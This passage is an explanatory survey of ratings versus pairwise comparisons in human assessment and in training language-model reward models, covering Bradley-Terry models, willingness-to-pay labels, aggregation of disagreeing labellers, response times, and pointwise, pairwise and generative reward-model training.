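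Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares proposed a statistical model that uses Thurstone's law to recover some of it. The model treats each statement as having a pull on the person, which depends on the trait it describes. If both statements describe high levels of a trait, the choice depends on the difference between the two traits, which is 9 − 7 = 2 for Ana and 5 − 3 = 2 for Ben. But suppose the second statement is "I avoid talking to strangers", with a pull of 10 minus the person's sociability:

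| | Pull of "I finish what I start" | Pull of "I avoid talking to strangers" | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 10 − 7 = 3 | The first |
| Ben | 5 | 10 − 3 = 7 | The second |

The choice now depends on the sum of the two traits, so it separates Ana from Ben. But an applicant can also see which statement sounds better. The pairs that reveal the most about a person's absolute level are therefore often the easiest to fake.

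Comparisons can also reveal that a person has no consistent order to measure. According to HSE University's *In Assessing Motivation, Rating Scales Are Far from the Best Choice*, about 40% of respondents could not rank their motives consistently. They might put motive A above B, B above C, and C above A. Ratings cannot show this, because any three numbers can be put in order. Such circles can also arise by chance. Someone who answered at random when comparing three motives would produce one a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

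### Items, judges and purposes

Comparisons suit complex work that people can put side by side and whose quality is a matter of judgment. Jones and Davies say comparisons are unlikely to help with spelling tests or multiple-choice papers, where anyone can count the right answers. They recommend comparisons when the items vary a great deal. Judges can even compare answers to different exam papers if both show achievement in the same subject, which they couldn't do with a rubric written for one paper. Ratings are the safer choice for recordings and other material that judges must take in one piece at a time.

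Comparisons are also useful when many judges each see only some of the items, because there is no need to correct for how severe each judge is. Judges usually need little training, but they must know the subject. Whitehouse and Pollitt found that judges should be teaching at the level of the work they assess. With only two or three raters who can each see everything, benchmark rating is likely to take less work.

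Each comparison is quick, but comparisons can take longer in total than ratings if each document is compared many times. At the lawyers' speeds, scoring 100 documents once with a rubric would take about 8 hours. Comparing each document 12 times would require 600 comparisons and take about 19 hours, which is more than the total time two lawyers would need to each score every document. *JudgmentBench* avoided this problem because three documents form exactly three pairs, so both methods needed the same number of judgments.

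The purpose of the assessment matters at least as much. A rubric can show a student what to improve in an essay, while a ranking shows only where the essay stands. A scale built from comparisons also can't show whether the best item is good enough, because it fixes only the gaps between scores. Examiners get around this by mixing in essays with known grades, including some at the boundary between two grades. This places each new essay relative to that boundary, as long as the judges compare it with enough of the others.

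## What comparisons leave out

When developers train language models on comparisons, people usually compare each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The developers therefore have no equivalent of the examiners' essays with known grades, and some of what they would want to know is missing from the data, however many comparisons people make.

### No zero and no common scale

Suppose a reward model gives two answers the scores r_A and r_B. Adding any constant c to both leaves the Bradley-Terry probability unchanged:

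σ((r_A + c) − (r_B + c)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The constant can differ for every prompt, because no comparison connects answers to different prompts. If a reward model scores two answers to one prompt 3 and 1, and two answers to another prompt 9 and 7, people's choices give no reason to think that the answer scored 7 is better than the answer scored 3. They also don't show whether any of the four answers is good enough to use. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends testing such a model on how well it predicts new choices and on how a system trained with it behaves.

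The missing constant does no harm if a chatbot has to answer every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt never changes which of two language models is better overall. Both models have to answer the prompt, so both gain the same amount. The constant matters when the chatbot has another option, such as declining to answer, trying again or passing the question to a person.

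In *best-of-N sampling*, for example, a system writes N answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. If all N are bad, the user gets the least bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting people reject both answers as well as choose between them. They fix the score of rejection at zero, so an answer's score becomes the logarithm of the odds that people choose it rather than reject everything. With invented percentages:

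| | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 60% | 30% | 10% | +1.79 | +1.10 |
| Second prompt | 20% | 10% | 70% | −1.25 | −1.95 |

People choose answer A twice as often as answer B on both prompts, so the prompts would look the same from comparisons alone. The rejections show that both answers to the first prompt are acceptable and that both answers to the second are unacceptable.

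This gives each prompt a zero but doesn't put the prompts on a common scale. Rho and Lee assume that people demand more of a factual answer than of a creative one, so +1 can mean different levels of quality on different prompts. The zero also depends on how strict people are, and on Chatbot Arena their strictness changed over the months. Developers can also shift the zero by accident. If they discard half of the rejections to balance their data, every score rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, and an answer that deserved −0.5 now looks acceptable. Rho and Lee point out that HelpSteer2, a public dataset, excludes cases in which people marked both answers as invalid.

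Rho and Lee tested their method with a tiny language model that continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier stood in for human judges, and a continuation counted as acceptable if the classifier found it more positive than negative. On 1,000 prompts, picking the best of 32 continuations instead of writing one improved the average. But the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model passed as acceptable rose from 104 to 210, because a larger search gives the reward model more chances to overrate an answer. Enforcing the standard defined by the extra label took a stricter pass mark. Rho and Lee cut the number to 63 by raising the pass mark well above zero and searching in two batches of 16.

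### A spelling fix and a medical error

Comparisons contain some information about the strength of a preference, since the Bradley-Terry gap between two answers grows with how consistently people choose the better one. But consistency reflects how obvious a difference is as well as how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. If people prefer the corrected answer 99% of the time in both cases, both gaps are ln 99, or about 4.6. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to measure how consistently people prefer one answer.

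Comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another, which becomes a problem when training improves some answers at the expense of others. In another example, one model corrects a medical error, which is worth 100 points, and a second model improves two other answers by 0.2 points each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the first is better by 99.6 points in total.

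Whitfill and Slocum prove that no learning algorithm that receives only comparisons can always choose the best model. The theorem has four premises:

- The developer has a consistent preference between whole language models. Given some standard technical conditions, this makes a model's value the sum of the values of its answers over all prompts.
- Each comparison reveals which of two answers to a prompt is better, and nothing else. There can be any number of comparisons, and they contain no errors.
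- The algorithm has to choose from a limited set of models, and there may be no model in the set that is best on every prompt.
- The algorithm must choose the best available model whatever the developer's preference and whatever the set.

The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts, and two possible developers. In numbers:

| | Model 1 is better on the first prompt by | Model 2 is better on the second prompt by | Better model overall |
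|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Developer Q | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

P and Q prefer the same answer to each prompt, so they supply identical comparisons. The algorithm therefore chooses the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

The second premise could be wrong. If people made fewer mistakes the more an answer mattered, repeated comparisons would reveal the strength of their preferences, though the spelling example suggests that mistakes don't follow importance so neatly. Or training might improve every answer at once, in which case knowing the direction of each preference would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum tested this second possibility with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. During training, the average error on 100 held-out comparisons fell, but the error rose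 on 27% of them. Trade-offs therefore seem to be common, although some of those rises could be ordinary failures to generalise. The theorem also covers only the worst case, so a developer can't use it to predict how often an algorithm will choose the wrong model or how much worse that model will be.

### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy, borrowed from economics, is to ask people for their *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Unlike ratings on an ordinary scale, these amounts are proportional, so a $5 improvement counts as much as five $1 improvements. The learner adjusts its scores for the two answers until the difference between them is close to the stated amount. With enough accurate amounts, this method provably selects the best available model.

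Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 of these judgments in a dataset called CardinalPrefs. Labellers reported that stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. Whitfill and Slocum then compared ordinary DPO, which uses only the choices, with a version that uses the amounts. The version that uses the amounts predicted new amounts with 55.92% lower squared error. So the amounts follow a pattern that a model can learn, but the comparison favoured this version because only it had been trained to predict amounts.

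The test closest to the situation in the theorem used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. The method that used amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for ordinary DPO. However, the same labellers gave both the amounts and the overall verdicts, and may have kept them consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

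When a reward model supplied exact strengths in place of people, the method that used amounts reached a 50% higher average score than DPO. With the human judgments, the gains were smaller:

| | Ordinary DPO | DPO with stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's choices on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with each pair weighted by its stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
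| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of test prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the pairs into substance and style. As the theory predicts, the model trained on amounts gave up some style for substance. But most of the percentages are close to 50%, and they depend heavily on one training setting, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When Whitfill and Slocum varied this penalty, the first figure for the method that used amounts ranged from 34% to 65%. That method still did better than DPO at every setting when they weighted the pairs by amount.

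Money measures value only if a dollar means the same thing on every prompt and to every labeller. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that a rich labeller doesn't count for more. This assumes that all labellers care about the improvements equally overall. The payments were also hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were broadly similar. If people exaggerated every amount by the same factor, the rescaling would cancel it, but it wouldn't correct for people exaggerating only the improvements that sound important. For some judgments, labellers compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of using money, and the dataset mixes the two kinds of judgment.

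Five people, some undergraduates and some freelancers, made all the judgments. Only one person judged each training pair, and on a small shared set the five agreed about 67% of the time. In the paper's example of a highly valued improvement, the worse answer was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. Labellers can evidently tell an answer from a non-answer, but this is an easy test. If a labeller doesn't notice a wrong dosage, their judgment won't help correct it.

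Willingness to pay also measures only the difference between two answers. Someone might pay $5 to replace a terrible answer with a bad one, and the same $5 to replace a good answer with an excellent one. Adding a constant to both answers' scores doesn't change the difference between them, so willingness to pay gives different prompts a common unit but no zero point.

### When people disagree

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is about one developer's preference, whereas most training data pool the choices of many anonymous people. Suppose 51% of them mildly prefer A and 49% strongly prefer B:

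| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 51% of people | 6 | 5 |
| 49% of people | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 4.04 | 6.96 |

If 51% of people prefer answer A to answer B and everyone chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 51% of the comparisons and scores ln(51/49), or 0.04, more than B. The gap would be the same if the 51% felt strongly and the 49% hardly cared. Later training can magnify the gap, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains. If the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak enough to multiply score gaps by 100, the odds of the model giving A rather than B rise 55-fold.

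*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic case, in which a chatbot helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training the chatbot on their choices makes it mention the grants less often, which greatly harms the few students who need them.

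Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to pooled comparisons rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders answers by the share of comparisons they win against randomly drawn alternatives. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

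With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. With more, the winner can depend on which other answers people saw. Suppose A beats B 51% to 49%, and developers then add C, a copy of B that everyone finds slightly worse. B wins 49% of the time against A and always against C, an average of 74.5%, while A wins 51% against each. B moves to the top although nobody has changed their mind. Adding a slightly worse copy of A instead would keep A in front. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural risk with language models, which often write many versions of the same answer.

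A developer may still want something like the Borda count, because it favours answers that most people find acceptable over divisive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda count ranks answers by their average value if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet that condition, because the disagreement is concentrated on one subject.

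People with weak preferences may also choose inconsistently, so comparisons can reveal some of the missing information about how strongly people feel. If everyone in the 51/49 example chose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from their own values, the majority, who mildly prefer A, would choose it only 73% of the time. The minority would almost always choose B, so B would win 63% of the comparisons. But the formula predicts nearly the same choices for a strong preference as for a very strong one. If 80% of people prefer A by 2 points and 20% prefer B by 10, A wins 70% of the comparisons, although B is better by 0.4 points on average.

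Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this can get. They define *distortion* as the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value a training method achieves, in the worst case. In their model, each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, where a higher β makes people more likely to choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. Even then, no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5.

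Their proof uses an example in which one good answer is hidden among many ordinary ones. Suppose about 20% of people value this special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and each ordinary answer at 0.1. On average, the special answer is worth 0.2 and each ordinary one 0.08. In comparisons between the special answer and an ordinary one, the minority almost always votes for the special answer, which exactly balances the majority's slight preference for the ordinary one. Every answer therefore wins half of its comparisons against every other, so nobody can identify the special answer from the comparisons alone.

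Standard RLHF without a penalty for departing from the starting model has a weaker guarantee, about 6.4 for the same β. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when two answers get their scores mostly from comparisons with a third answer that the language model rarely gives. Another method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer to any rival policy's at least half the time, and it doesn't use scores. These are worst cases designed to defeat a method, so they don't measure how much value existing chatbots lose.

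Siththaranjan and colleagues provide some evidence from real data. In a dataset published by Anthropic, people chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, and a model trained on both halves did so for 25.1%. They also trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when the judgments conflict. Penalising answers with wide ranges reduced the figure to 13.4%.

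### Comparing one person's 9 with another's

A reward model trained on scores would learn the averages in the 51/49 table and rank B higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting scores by least squares recovers average value. But this average is meaningful only if one person's 9 represents as much value as another's. The minority may care more, or they may just use more of the scale. If a developer corrects for differences in scale use by stretching each person's ratings to the same range, everyone's favourite becomes 1 and the other answer becomes 0. A then wins by 51 to 49 again, because the correction also removes real differences in how strongly people care.

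Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for fairness and efficiency. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1977 that traces this result to the assumption that one person's values can't be compared with another's. Dropping the assumption makes it possible to average people's values, but someone then has to decide how to compare them. Anyone who averages ratings makes that decision implicitly, by treating equal numbers as equal values.

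Ratings also give people a reason to exaggerate. Someone in the minority can raise B's average by rating it 10 instead of 9, whereas in a comparison they can only vote for it. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Some developers may not want to maximise average value. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about fairness might choose the first. One comparison per person doesn't provide enough information to make this choice, because an indifferent population and a strongly divided one would both split 50:50. Two comparisons per person can be enough under certain assumptions.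 In the simplest case, each person answers the same question twice, and indifferent people would often contradict themselves while people with strong views would not. Developers would need to record which judgments came from the same person.

### Cheaper signs of strength

The simplest addition to a comparison is a grade, such as "slightly better" or "clearly better". *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) treats the stronger grade as a sign that the difference in value exceeds some threshold. It notes that people find grading easier than giving exact values, and that many datasets already include such grades. But people may place the threshold differently, and the top grade has no upper limit, so an obvious spelling fix and a corrected medical error could both be "clearly better".

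*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested several signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset of language-model answers judged by 227 crowdworkers. The method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order as well as the choices. Using people's own "slight" and "clear" labels raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. Agreement is a useful guide to which labels to trust, but like consistency, it partly reflects how obvious a difference is. The benchmark checks only whether the reward model puts answers in the right order, so it can't show whether the learned strengths are correct.

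Response times take no extra effort to record, and psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. The usual explanation is the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. Evidence builds up faster when the difference in value is larger. Suppose one preference is twice as strong as another, but people choose the better option over 99% of the time in both cases. The choices look almost identical, but people decide in about half the time when the preference is stronger. This is why response times add the most information when preferences are strong, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found.

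Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can reveal a population's average preference, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. They tested this on simulated data and on people's choices between smaller payments sooner and larger payments later. Their main proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning they need the same amount of evidence before deciding, so comparing one person with another again rests on an assumption. Under this assumption, a cautious labeller who needs twice as much evidence would seem to care only about half as much as they do.

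On MultiPref, response times were a poor sign of how strong a preference was, even though Kaufmann and colleagues compared each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times. They suggest that the recorded times may have included answering other questions about each pair. Long answers are also a problem, because the time spent reading and checking them has little to do with how much someone cares. An annotator can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need minutes to check a dosage, so treating faster choices as stronger preferences would make the spelling fix look more important.

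## Reward models trained on scores and on comparisons

A developer who has scores for several answers to the same prompt can train a reward model on the scores or on the differences between them, and the two methods can produce quite different reward models.

### Three losses

Training adjusts a reward model to make a penalty, called the *loss*, as small as possible. Suppose a rater gives two answers to the same prompt 8 and 9 points, and the reward model currently gives them 6 and 6.5:

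| Training | Loss | Penalty here |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | (model's score − rater's score)², added up over the answers | (6 − 8)² + (6.5 − 9)² = 10.25 |
| Pairwise, from differences | (model's difference − rater's difference)² | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| Pairwise, from choices (Bradley-Terry) | −ln σ(winner's score − loser's score) | −ln σ(0.5) = 0.47 |

Most of the pointwise penalty comes from scoring both answers too low, which doesn't affect the pairwise losses. The difference loss is zero whenever the gap is exactly 1, whether the model's scores are 8 and 9 or 108 and 109. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the fact that the second answer won. This loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so training keeps widening the gap unless other choices conflict with this one or the developer sets a limit.

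A prompt with 512 answers has 130,816 pairs of answers, but Lee and colleagues use a shortcut that computes the difference loss without going through every pair. Suppose a model's errors on four answers are 2, 2, 3 and 5. The six squared differences between them add up to 24. Subtracting the average error of 3 leaves −1, −1, 0 and 2, whose squares add up to 6, and multiplying by the number of answers gives 24 again. Training on differences therefore ignores the model's average error on each prompt.

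### When hard prompts mislead

Imagine eight scored answers to two prompts:

| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 8, 8, 8 | 9 |
| Hard prompt | 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Average over both prompts | 6.75 | 5.25 |

The short answers are 1 point better on each prompt, but most of the long answers belong to the easy prompt, so long answers average 1.5 points higher. A pointwise model given only an answer's length would therefore learn to score long answers higher. Its average squared error would be 4.69, while a model that correctly scored short answers 1 point higher would have an error of at least 6.25. The difference loss would be zero for the correct model.

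This happens only under two conditions. First, long answers have to be more common on easy prompts. If each prompt had two long and two short answers, the short ones would correctly have the higher average. Second, the model has to lack the information to distinguish the easy prompt from the hard one. If it could add 5 points for the easy prompt, it would fit all eight scores exactly.

Real reward models take the prompt as input, so they can learn some of this, but not influences that are undetectable from the text, such as which rater scored that prompt.

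### Why neither method always wins

Lee and colleagues analyse the general problem in a setting where each prompt has several scored answers. Each score is the sum of a part the model can learn, a shift that is the same for every answer to that prompt, and random noise. They measure success by *regret*, the difference in quality between the best available answer and the one the model ranks highest. The shift does not affect regret directly, because it changes the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount.

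When training picks from a finite list of possible models, Lee and colleagues' guarantee for pointwise training includes an error caused by the shifts, which more data does not remove. Their guarantee for pairwise training has no such error. Pairwise training also makes better use of extra answers to the same prompt, because an error that depends on the size of the scores shrinks with the total number of answers rather than only with the number of prompts. They also construct a case in which pointwise training keeps choosing worse answers however many prompts it gets, while pairwise training almost certainly ends up choosing the best ones.

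For linear models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, the result is less one-sided. In an everyday version of one of the paper's examples, each correct fact in an answer is worth 3 points and nothing else counts. Of the answers, 99% contain one fact and 1% contain two. A pointwise learner can work out what a fact is worth from any answer, since an answer with one fact scores 3. A pairwise learner needs two answers with different numbers of facts, which make up only about 2% of random pairs. It therefore has much less useful data, and noise affects its estimate more.

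Suppose a generous rater adds 2 points to every answer. An answer with one fact now scores 5, so the pointwise learner estimates that a fact is worth about 5. The pairwise learner still estimates the correct value of 3, provided it has a useful pair to compare. Comparing answers by the difference in their scores removes the rater's bias but can increase the variance of the estimate.

Lee and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 200 prompts and eight scored answers to each. There were two kinds of answer, and which kind was better depended on the prompt. For each prompt, one kind was rarer in the training data. The table shows the regret of pointwise training minus that of pairwise training, so a positive number means pairwise training did better. The shift sizes are on a scale where the true values have a typical size of 1.

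| Share of the rarer kind | No shift | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.005 |

With a 2% share, only about 30 of the 200 prompts would have both kinds of answer, yet pairwise training was barely worse even without any shift. It failed badly only when the rarer kind was missing altogether, where pointwise training could still learn by comparing scores across prompts. In the last row, the shifts hardly mattered because both kinds of answer were equally common on every prompt, as in the example with two long and two short answers.

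Lee and colleagues then tried real answers from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which wrote 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts covering chat, mathematics, programming and summarising. Three existing reward models scored the answers. The researchers trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts, with between 2 and 512 scored answers per prompt, and used the scorers to choose the best answer to each of the other 200.

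With 64 or more scored answers per prompt, pairwise training had lower regret for all three sets of scores. At 512 answers, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. The number of answers may matter because taking differences between scores discards each prompt's average score. That average is half of the data if a prompt has two scored answers, but only 0.2% if it has 512.

Few developers could pay people to score 64 answers to every prompt, which for 800 prompts would take 51,200 ratings. The test may also have favoured differences because two of the three reward models, from the Skywork series, were trained on comparisons. Their scores could therefore contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which differencing removes. But the largest gain came with the third reward model, ArmoRM, so this can't be the whole explanation.

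Earlier experiments gave mixed results too. Lee and colleagues report that when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games in 2017, neither comparisons nor numerical scores consistently led to better play. Lee and colleagues also cite more recent studies in which pairwise training worked better for guiding mathematical reasoning and ranking speech recordings by quality. In their own test on 100 competition mathematics problems, pairwise training led to one more correct answer with one type of scorer and three more with another, differences that could easily be chance.

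### Do people's ratings match their choices?

These tests start from scores and vary only the loss. In practice, developers also have to decide whether to ask people for ratings or for choices, and the replies may not match. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. They turned ratings from 1 to 7 into verdicts by checking which answer in a pair had the higher rating, and compared these with direct choices. The verdicts differed for about 60% of pairs, both for people and for GPT-3.5. Most of these mismatches involve ties:

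| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method and a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties are common partly because a seven-point scale has few values. GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so 57% of its pairs had equal ratings. Its pairwise choices also include artificial ties, because Bansal and colleagues asked it to compare each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed.

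Ties explain only part of the disagreement between ratings and choices. When both methods produced a winner, they picked opposite ones about a third of the time for people and slightly more often for GPT-3.5. People also disagree with each other when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choices matched the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. The same rule applied to the table gives 63.1% agreement between people's ratings and choices, so switching methods seems to have changed the verdicts about as much as switching annotators did.

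Some mismatches may still reflect a real difference in what people attend to when they rate and when they compare. In one of the paper's examples, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one because the other was dull, while people rating the denser answer marked it down for not following the instructions. But the paper's abstract describes a case in which raters favoured the denser answer, so there may be no general rule.

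Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and people judged the results against answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate:

| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
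|---|---|---|
| By choosing between answers | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating each answer | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Training on choices looked much better when people judged by choosing, but not when they judged by rating. With 553 test prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the second row shows no real difference. The pattern remained when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into choices before training, so it probably comes from the judgments more than from the training loss. The choices cost $600 to collect, and the ratings cost $150. A developer who tests a reward model with only the kind of judgment it learned from may overestimate its advantage.

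### Seeing one answer or both

Researchers also use "pairwise" for a reward model that takes two answers together and predicts which is better. This differs from pairwise training, since a standard Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on pairs but scores each answer separately.

In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs on computer-generated videos of traffic. They needed a model that could tell which of two images of the same car looked more realistic. They made the training pairs automatically by giving the video generator less guidance for one version, which made the car look worse. Both designs used the same image-recognition network and learned from pairs. On new pairs, the model given both images together was right 95% of the time, and the model that scored each image separately was right 91%.

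A model that takes both answers as input can compare their details directly, but its output can depend on which answer comes first. Zhang and colleagues run the comparison in both orders and average the results, which cancels any fixed bonus for coming first. Suppose the answers are two images, and the model favours image A by 1.2 when A comes first and image B by 0.8 when B comes first. A's average lead is (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2, which gives it a 55% chance of being better.

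*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead presents each pair in both orders during training. This removes an easy shortcut but does not guarantee consistent verdicts on new pairs. Recording a tie when the verdict changes, as Bansal and colleagues do, is safe, but it takes two calls per pair and discards any weak preference that remains.

### Judges that write reasons first

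A standard reward model takes an answer and outputs a number. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes an assessment and then gives a score or a verdict. Developers can train it with reinforcement learning by rewarding assessments that lead to the right result.

Most public data record choices between answers without scores, which makes it hard to train models that score one answer at a time. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses each choice to check the model's scores. The model assesses the preferred and rejected answers separately, several times each. Suppose the preferred answer gets 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the rejected one gets 5, 6, 6 and 7. The rejected answer's average is 6, so the assessments that gave the preferred answer 7, 8 or 9 receive a reward for scoring it above that average, and the one that gave it 6 does not. The preferred answer's average is 7.5,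 so all four assessments of the rejected answer receive the same reward for scoring it below that average. These four have no effect on training, because training compares each reward with the average of its group.

Song and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the same 21,000 human comparisons. RM-Bench tests whether a model detects small errors and is unaffected by style, and JudgeBench contains difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

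| | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model, one answer at a time | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| Generative model, both answers together | 84.3% | 71.1% |
| IRPM, one answer at a time | 79.6% | 74.6% |

JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by 4 to 5 points either way. On RM-Bench, seeing both answers helped, but IRPM closed about half of the gap between the Bradley-Terry model and the model that saw both. IRPM does well partly because it writes reasons. When Song and colleagues made a smaller version give only a score, its average on the two benchmarks fell from 74.0% to 71.6%.

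IRPM also improved when its training took into account how strong people's preferences were. Leaving out the weakest preferences raised the smaller version's average from 70.7% to 72.9%, although this nearly halved the training data. Requiring a wider gap between the scores when people had called one answer "much better" added another 1.1 points.

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same method, but its model also writes criteria suited to the prompt before it scores the answer. Jian and colleagues compared it with Bradley-Terry models trained on the same data:

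| Models with 8 billion parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.1% | 71.0% | 62.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | 86.3% | 70.3% | 56.2% |
| PaTaRM | 84.3% | 78.7% | 74.7% |

The Bradley-Terry model did best on RewardBench, an older and more general test, but training made it worse on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, possibly because it learned to rely on style. When Jian and colleagues used the models to choose the best of eight answers, PaTaRM did better in 18 of 20 comparisons across both model sizes, though some of the differences were tiny.

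These results show that a model can learn from comparisons and still score one answer at a time without losing much accuracy. They are not a fair test of scores against comparisons as training data, because all the models learned from comparisons. As with other models trained this way, the models' scores are not necessarily comparable between prompts. A generative model may already associate 7 out of 10 with a certain level of quality, but this training doesn't check that association.

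### How scores drift to the extremes

Song and colleagues also tried a version closer to the Bradley-Terry formula, with σ(preferred score − rejected score) as the reward, but training collapsed as the scores kept spreading apart. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Think Before You Score* with a model that judges generated images. Scores for preferred images drifted towards the top of the scale and scores for rejected ones towards the bottom.

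When the reward is the sigmoid (σ) of the difference between two scores, a model can increase it by exaggerating that difference. A model that scores two answers 7 and 5 gets σ(2) = 0.88, while one that scores them 9 and 3 gets σ(6), or more than 0.99, although both put the answers in the right order. Bai and colleagues fixed this by giving the full reward once a score is far enough from the other answer's average, so widening the gap further doesn't increase the reward. IRPM's rule has the same effect.

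The logarithm in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss partly protects against exaggerated reward gaps. Suppose 88% of people prefer A to B. The average loss is 0.37 when A's reward exceeds B's by 2, but 0.72 when the gap is 6, because the 12% who choose B add a very large penalty. If training instead maximizes the probability the model assigns to each person's choice, the penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1. Widening the gap from 2 to 6 then raises the average probability from 0.79 to 0.88, even though the larger gap understates how divided people are. The logarithm helps only if the data contain conflicting choices, and data with one choice per pair may contain none.

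Bai and colleagues first trained their model on about 48,000 images with written criteria and scores to teach it how to use the scale. They then trained it on about 4,000 pairs so that it could detect slight differences between images that deserve similar scores. For example, two edited photographs can both follow the instructions, while the edit in one blends in slightly better with its surroundings.

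### The cost of comparing everything

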